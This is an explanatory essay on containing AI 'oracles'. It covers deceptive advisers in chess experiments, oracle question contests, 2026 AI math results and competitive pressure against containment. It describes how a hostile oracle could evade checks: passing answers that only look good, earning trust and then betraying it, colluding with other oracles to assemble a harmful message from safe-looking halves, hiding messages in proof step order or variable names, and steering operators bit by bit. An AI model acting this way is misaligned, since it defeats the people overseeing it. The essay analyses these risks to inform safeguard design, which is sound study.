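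Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, explain why being able to check an answer matters so much when the adviser may be hostile. They consider an adviser that suggests inputs to a mathematical function for a client who wants the highest possible output. If the client can easily calculate the output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of the client's time. If the client can only estimate it, the adviser will look for suggestions that score well on the estimate but are actually bad. Similarly, if people were designing a bridge in a simulation, a hostile adviser would propose changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw.

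The usual signs of quality become unreliable under these conditions. A bridge design that passes nine out of ten tests would ordinarily be promising. But if it came from an adviser that knew which test the engineers would leave out, it might be a worse choice than a design drawn at random.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a way to score some answers of this kind. If people ask which of several research projects will succeed, they can fund the oracle's choice and a second project drawn at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This gives the oracle a reason to choose well, but people must fund a second project and wait a long time for the results. The score therefore can't help them decide whether to trust the answer when they read it. People also make the final judgement of success, and a persuasive project could mislead them.

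Part of a hard question can sometimes be stated as a theorem. For example, engineers might ask for a bridge design and a proof that the bridge carries a certain load under a stated model of steel and wind. The proof would rule out calculation errors, but it would not cover corrosion if the model omits it, and a system searching for a weakness would look for such omissions.

### Practising on chess advisers

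Miller and colleagues suggest that people practise with advisers that are superhuman at only one thing. In their proposal, a chess player receives advice from a program that is much stronger than either player. The program is either friendly, giving advice to help the player win, or hostile, giving advice to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which one is present. The player picks a move before seeing the advice, then keeps it or switches to one the program proposes, which shows whether the advice has any effect.

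The main question was what chance of being friendly an adviser needs before it is worth listening to. If players do best to ignore advisers below a 40% chance, that would be worse news about future oracles than a threshold of 20%.

In very simple games the threshold can be low. If a prize is behind one of N doors and the player has a single guess, the player should follow the adviser whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, the player should follow even an adviser that is 89% likely to be hostile, because guessing alone succeeds only 10% of the time and a wrong door carries no extra penalty.

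The threshold rises steeply when a wrong answer can do real damage. If following a hostile adviser would do twenty times as much harm as following a friendly one would do good, the player should follow only if the adviser is more than 95% likely to be friendly. A reader deciding whether to carry out a policy plan is in a situation much closer to this one than to the ten doors.

Good advice in the past may not show that an adviser can be trusted. In another of their games, the player opens two doors in turn, and one door hides a trap that works only in the second round. A friendly adviser wants to earn trust in the first round, but a hostile one can copy anything it does and then send the player into the trap. The one-question design has no second round, so a system gains nothing by building trust within it, and the people reading its answer have no track record to judge it by.

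The experiments that followed were smaller than this proposal and differed from it. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which people acted as the advisers. Alex, a fairly weak player, faced a computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make Alex lose. Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

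*Deception Chess* includes the players' own explanations. Alex judged each suggested move on its merits, without trying to work out who was lying, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves. That is encouraging for people who hope to evaluate answers they could not have produced. But the liar Alex trusted had planned to give honest advice for most of the game and betray Alex near the end, and the computer's position collapsed before the liar had the chance. The same liar also invented a danger to put Alex off a strong-looking move, and later analysis showed that the danger was real. Zane thought the result was mildly hopeful but worried that it wouldn't carry over to a larger gap in skill.

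Other chess research suggests that deceiving may be easier than helping. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studied team games in which strong programs share a side with weaker partners. A version that played only to trick the weak opponent scored 62.5%, while one that played only to help its own weak partner scored 57.0%. The researchers suspect that tricking is simpler because it requires looking fewer moves ahead. Both versions made moves rather than giving advice, so the evidence about oracles is indirect.

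Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* that one deceptive member in a team of four AI agents turned a typical advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of nearly three. With a weak but honest member instead, the team was still about one pawn ahead.

None of these experiments measured the threshold that Miller and colleagues asked about. Zane organised only one more game, in which the player was new to chess, the advisers were stronger than before, and time was short. The honest adviser struggled to justify suggestions to someone who could follow only a move or two ahead. That adviser called one capture a horrible blunder, but the player made the capture on a dishonest adviser's recommendation and lost the game.

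## Usefulness, repeated questions and the people who act on the answers

Operators who take all these precautions still need a useful question to ask. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would get useful work out of an oracle without adding to the risk. Entrants could choose a counterfactual oracle or a low-bandwidth one. Either kind would run once per episode and receive its reward before the episode ended, and people generally could not give the same problem to another oracle.

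Armstrong announced the winners almost a year later in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for counterfactual oracles with suggestions for predicting what people would achieve if they did difficult work themselves. One was to predict the most highly rated posts on an AI safety research forum over some future period, assuming nobody saw the prediction. In an erasure event, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction matches them. In all other runs, researchers can immediately read what might otherwise have taken them months to work out.

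Wei Dai and a user called William_S shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth oracles. In William_S's proposal, people with a plan for building a safe AI list possible lines of criticism and let the oracle pick one. They spend a fixed time on that line and on another drawn at random, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. Wei Dai suggested asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The reward increases with the seriousness of the crime that investigators uncover there.

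William_S's idea fits the low-bandwidth design much better than a list of places does. People write every entry on the list of criticisms, and a bad choice wastes only their time. A list of every ten-metre square of land would have about 1.5 trillion entries, or 40 bits. Nobody could examine such a list in advance, and a hostile system could use it to send the police to any address.

Armstrong split the remaining $300 among interesting but flawed ideas. A user called evhub received $50 for proposing that an oracle predict how a person would answer a question if the person could ask the oracle smaller questions, which it would answer in the same way. Wei Dai pointed out that if nobody may read the oracle's answers to the smaller questions either, people have to answer them all by hand to produce the correct answer used to score the oracle. With two smaller questions under each question and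 twenty levels below the first, that is about two million questions.

The winning ideas all need an oracle that knows a great deal about people. For example, it cannot predict next year's research posts without knowing what researchers think now, and that they are humans rather than the octopuses in davidad's example. Designs that use these questions therefore cannot rely on the system not knowing whom it is dealing with, and rely on the reward rule or the short list instead.

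One losing entry came closer to keeping people out of the process. It proposed using an oracle to recover forgotten bitcoin wallet passwords, with software pasting each password directly into the wallet so that no person read it. A wrong password would fail. But the entry's author admitted that the oracle might have to guess how the owner thinks, and would then need far more information than the wallet's address.

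### One prompt and 372 results

A forum critic of davidad's proposal doubted that many valuable tasks are both narrow and neutral. To design a faster processor, an AI would need to know how today's chip factories work, what tools are available and what customers want, preferably from a conversation about the trade-offs. An unconfined system could then buy land for a new factory, apply for permits and negotiate with suppliers. The critic thought that at most a few very narrow parts of this work would be the same in a universe with different physics.

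Mathematics is probably the best of those slices, and in 2026 it turned out to be a large one. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and in October published 722 papers that solved or made progress on 372 of those problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, which suggests that many of the results would fit into the ten hours of the theorem run.

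According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce.

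These runs were uncontained. OpenAI was testing what its model could do, and it did not try to keep the model ignorant of people or to stop people from reading what it wrote. The papers cite earlier work throughout, so the model clearly knew the human literature. Since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, outsiders can't judge how much the other prompts revealed. The most celebrated result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. The release is evidence about how much one question can achieve, but not about whether a box would have contained the model.

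OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took far more computing. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a report that the computing cost millions of dollars. Navier–Stokes was still one narrow question, and operators could in principle seal 10,000 agents in one box, but the box would have to contain them for more than three days.

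Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, although he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. Understanding them may take a while. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

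Her difficulty matters for the one-question design because, if the operators of the theorem run need a second AI to explain the proof, they must either talk to a persuasive machine again or do without the ideas that Aaronson expects to be valuable.

The critic's objection therefore applies to most engineering but not to mathematics. A chip designer might take from the design problem a theorem about the best arrangement of some circuit and give it to a sealed prover, but people would still have to build the chip themselves or use a system that knows far more about the world.

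### Five bits at a time

OpenAI's model produced a result on about 9% of its problems. At that rate, operators would need around eleven runs for each result, so they would be strongly tempted to ask many questions.

Suppose the shortest harmful message is 10 bits long, and two oracles each choose from a list of 32 answers. Each answer carries 5 bits and is safe by itself. Together, the two answers can form any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, including the harmful one. If people examine each list separately, they check 64 answers and may miss a dangerous pair. Four such oracles can produce more than a million combinations.

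The oracles can cooperate without communicating. Suppose an honest answer gets each of them an average reward of 0.8. If both send their halves of the harmful message and people release them, each gets 1. An oracle that sends its half alone gets 0. An oracle expects a higher reward from sending its half if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do the same. Two copies of one program facing similar questions could easily be that confident, because each can expect the other to reason as it does.

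The remedy is to settle each answer and its reward before asking the next question. The first oracle then earns 0.8 for honesty and 0 for half a message, whatever the second oracle does later. Its honest answer might still match the first half by accident, about once in 32 times if all answers were equally likely. But people now know the first answer, so they need to check only the 32 ways the second could complete it.

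Settling each question before asking the next is slow. The stock-picking oracle described earlier receives its reward after a week, so a hundred questions would take nearly two years. The remedy also assumes that each oracle cares only about its own episode. If the oracles share an aim that extends beyond one episode, the first has reason to send its half and leave the second to send the other.

Erasing the system's memory between runs helps, but operators can accidentally undo the benefit. Mathematicians normally build on earlier results, so the input file for the second run may well include a lemma from the first. The system could have hidden a message for the next run in the order of the proof's steps or the names of its variables. Including the lemma would also reveal that people had read the first answer and thought it worth using.

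More runs also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each run carries an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 4,000 runs is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

This figure is probably too high because it assumes that the runs are independent. If the danger comes entirely from a 0.1% chance that the system is hostile, and a hostile system would succeed on its first attempt, 4,000 runs are no more dangerous than one. The real risk lies between these two cases and grows with repetition if a hostile system needs several attempts or the operators become careless.

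### Can yes-or-no answers add up to a plan?

A forum contributor has sketched a proof that even an oracle limited to yes and no is dangerous if people keep using it. In the sketch, the oracle earns people's trust by answering correctly for a long time, while it works out a procedure that would achieve its own goal. Any procedure is an algorithm, so the oracle can write it as a string of n ones and zeros. People can recover the string by asking "is the first bit 1?", then about the second bit, and so on. After n questions they have the whole procedure, and they carry it out because they trust the oracle.

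A reader asked why anyone would put such questions to an oracle even once, let alone n times. Another replied that a malicious user would, for instance by requesting, one bit at a time, a program to take over the world. In that example the blame lies with the user rather than the oracle, but it does show that limiting each answer to one bit does not limit the total information a user can get through repeated questions.

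How long an oracle takes to deliver a program one bit at a time depends on how often the operators run it. At ten hours per run, a program of a million bits would take about 1,140 years. An oracle that answered one question per second could deliver it in less than twelve days.

The sketch has a gap if no user is malicious. The oracle's answers to ordinary questions form a long string, but nobody decodes that string as instructions. The oracle also can't choose the string freely, because it would have to answer some questions wrongly, and people would catch the wrong answers whenever they could check them.

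A better version of the argument doesn't involve code. Suppose a company asks the oracle whether to take option A or B at each stage of a project, and always follows the answer. Twenty answers select one of 2²⁰, or about a million, possible courses for the project. The oracle steers the company just by answering, and each choice may look reasonable to the people who make it. This danger is greatest for questions of judgement, where people may never discover that an answer was wrong.

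Another participant suggested planning all the questions in advance and resetting the oracle after each one, so that no answer can influence the next question. This would work well for a list of theorems. But a company cannot plan its twentieth decision before it has made the first nineteen. And a question that describes the project so far gives even a freshly reset system enough information to resume an old plan.

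In one of Wei Dai's contest entries, people would repeatedly ask a counterfactual oracle what a committee of humans would recommend doing next, and then do it. The recommendations could include further questions to the oracle. Wei Dai called the entry "Superintelligent Agents", which is accurate because the people and the oracle together act in the world, even though each run of the oracle only makes a prediction.

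### Who gets to use the answer

Even a perfectly contained and honest oracle gives power to whoever owns it. Another contest entry from Wei Dai proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle to find the most serious bug in a piece of software by naming a line of code and a type of error. The answer would need only a few bits, and experts could check it quickly. Wei Dai noted that the owner could then repair the bug or use it to attack everyone who runs the software, and that the crime-finding oracle could support a "minimally intrusive police state".

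Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether an AI could avoid this problem by giving advice that helps only people with good intentions. They model a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI can do calculations that are too hard for either player. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

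- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his.
- Both players receive the same advice, because the AI does not know who is asking.

Finding the defender's best strategy from scratch may be very hard, but in almost all such games, anyone who has that strategy can find the attacker's best reply by solving a system of linear equations. The proof relies on this difference. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker can solve these equations and can calculate at least as well as the defender, so advice that lets the defender find her best strategy also lets the attacker find his best reply.

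One of the simpler examples is about information. A treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one. If both choose the right place, they split it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If only the defender knows where it is, she gets all of it when the attacker guesses wrong and half when he guesses right, an average of three quarters. If the AI tells both of them, they always split it, so the defender gets half again.

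Carefully selecting which facts to publish can sometimes help. In another of their games, two of four equally likely facts would help the defender and the other two the attacker. Publishing everything leaves the defender with an average of one half, but publishing only the facts that favour her raises it to three quarters. Whoever selects the facts has to know which side each one will help.

These results mean that a one-question system that knows too little about its readers to manipulate them also can't refuse to help an attacker. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI might tell attackers from defenders by asking follow-up questions, but the one-question design forbids this. The operators alone must therefore decide who sees an answer. If they keep the file secret, the theorem about public advice does not apply until somebody steals the file or asks another oracle the same question.

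Mattsson and colleagues also doubt that an oracle could remain isolated and the only one of its kind, because if one group builds such a system, others will take that as evidence that they can too. They also ask why a highly capable AI would not act directly on the world or tamper with its containment. They raise these points when discussing the limits of their model. Their theorem assumes an AI that only gives advice, so it is not evidence that containment fails.

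### Alice and the machine she cannot understand

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online essay that Yudkowsky helped write, argues that a contained AI is either useless or unsafe. People could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never go near them, but then they would gain nothing from the AI. If the AI may instead advise one person, Alice, on building new technology, she has to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, since people could otherwise have invented the technology themselves. The AI is then acting on the world through her.

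In the essay's argument, Alice could be thoroughly suspicious and immune to flattery and still build a device whose real function she can't detect. The essay compares checking a superintelligence's invention to trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race that had a strong incentive to trick us.

This isn't true of every possible answer. Alice can safely use a machine-checked theorem, even one whose proof nobody understands, for anything that depends only on its truth. Where no such check exists, her position is worst where the gains are largest, because people are least able to inspect the inventions they could never have made without the AI.

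Alice could ask for a slightly less impressive design, such as one that uses only known components and comes with an explanation that engineers can test at every step. She would give up some performance for a device she understands. This would work only if her employer accepted the loss and no competitor were willing to build the better device without understanding it.

### Rivals and the time that containment buys

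The same essay states flatly that developers won't keep an advanced AI in a box, because companies earn more from systems that can read email and use the web. If one company kept its AI tightly confined, a more reckless one would build the system that shapes the future. Mattsson and colleagues also expect competition to work against any developer that deliberately limits how useful its AI's advice is to users.

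Events around the October release support this view. An advisory group of leading mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped to set up, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI followed the group's recommendations on publishing but declined this one. OpenAI argued that continuing would help it develop tools for science faster, and said it was working to release the model responsibly. Aaronson expects such abilities to spread rapidly to anyone with a subscription. The request OpenAI declined was far milder than containment, which would require a company to run its best model once, in a sealed room, and then switch it off.

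The world would therefore not be safe just because one group contained its system. Suppose that ten groups have equally dangerous systems and each has a 90% chance of keeping its own contained for a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even if the most careful group were certain to contain its system, that probability would rise only to about 39%.

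In one forum discussion, a participant maintained that everyone who has done useful work on oracles already knows that letting several organisations run them for long would be a disaster, and that the real question is what a group could achieve with the only oracle for about six months. Another participant replied that the main papers on containment, including those by Chalmers, Yampolskiy, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, do not mention any such limit on who runs an oracle or for how long, and leave the impression that a secure box would be enough. The first participant suggested that researchers avoid the subject in public because it sounds like a request to let them run the universe.

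Defenders of containment reply that it gives people more time, and Yampolskiy claimed no more than that. One forum author adds that even incomplete containment is useful, whereas a powerful system with nearly the right goals might still cause a catastrophe. The author thinks governments will have to regulate AI companies in any case, and regulators could require everyone to contain their systems. In principle, this would solve the problem of rivals, but the design would then depend on inspectors and international agreements at least as much as on concrete and Faraday cages.

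The value of a six-month lead would depend on what the group asks. In consecutive ten-hour runs, the group could ask about 440 questions. If these were theorems and the system did as well as OpenAI's model, about 40 would produce a result, and a proof checker could check each one immediately. But the group would presumably want help with making AI safe, and few parts of that problem exist as formal statements. William_S's question about the weakest point in a plan is closer to what they need. If people took a week to judge each answer before asking again, they could ask it 26 times.
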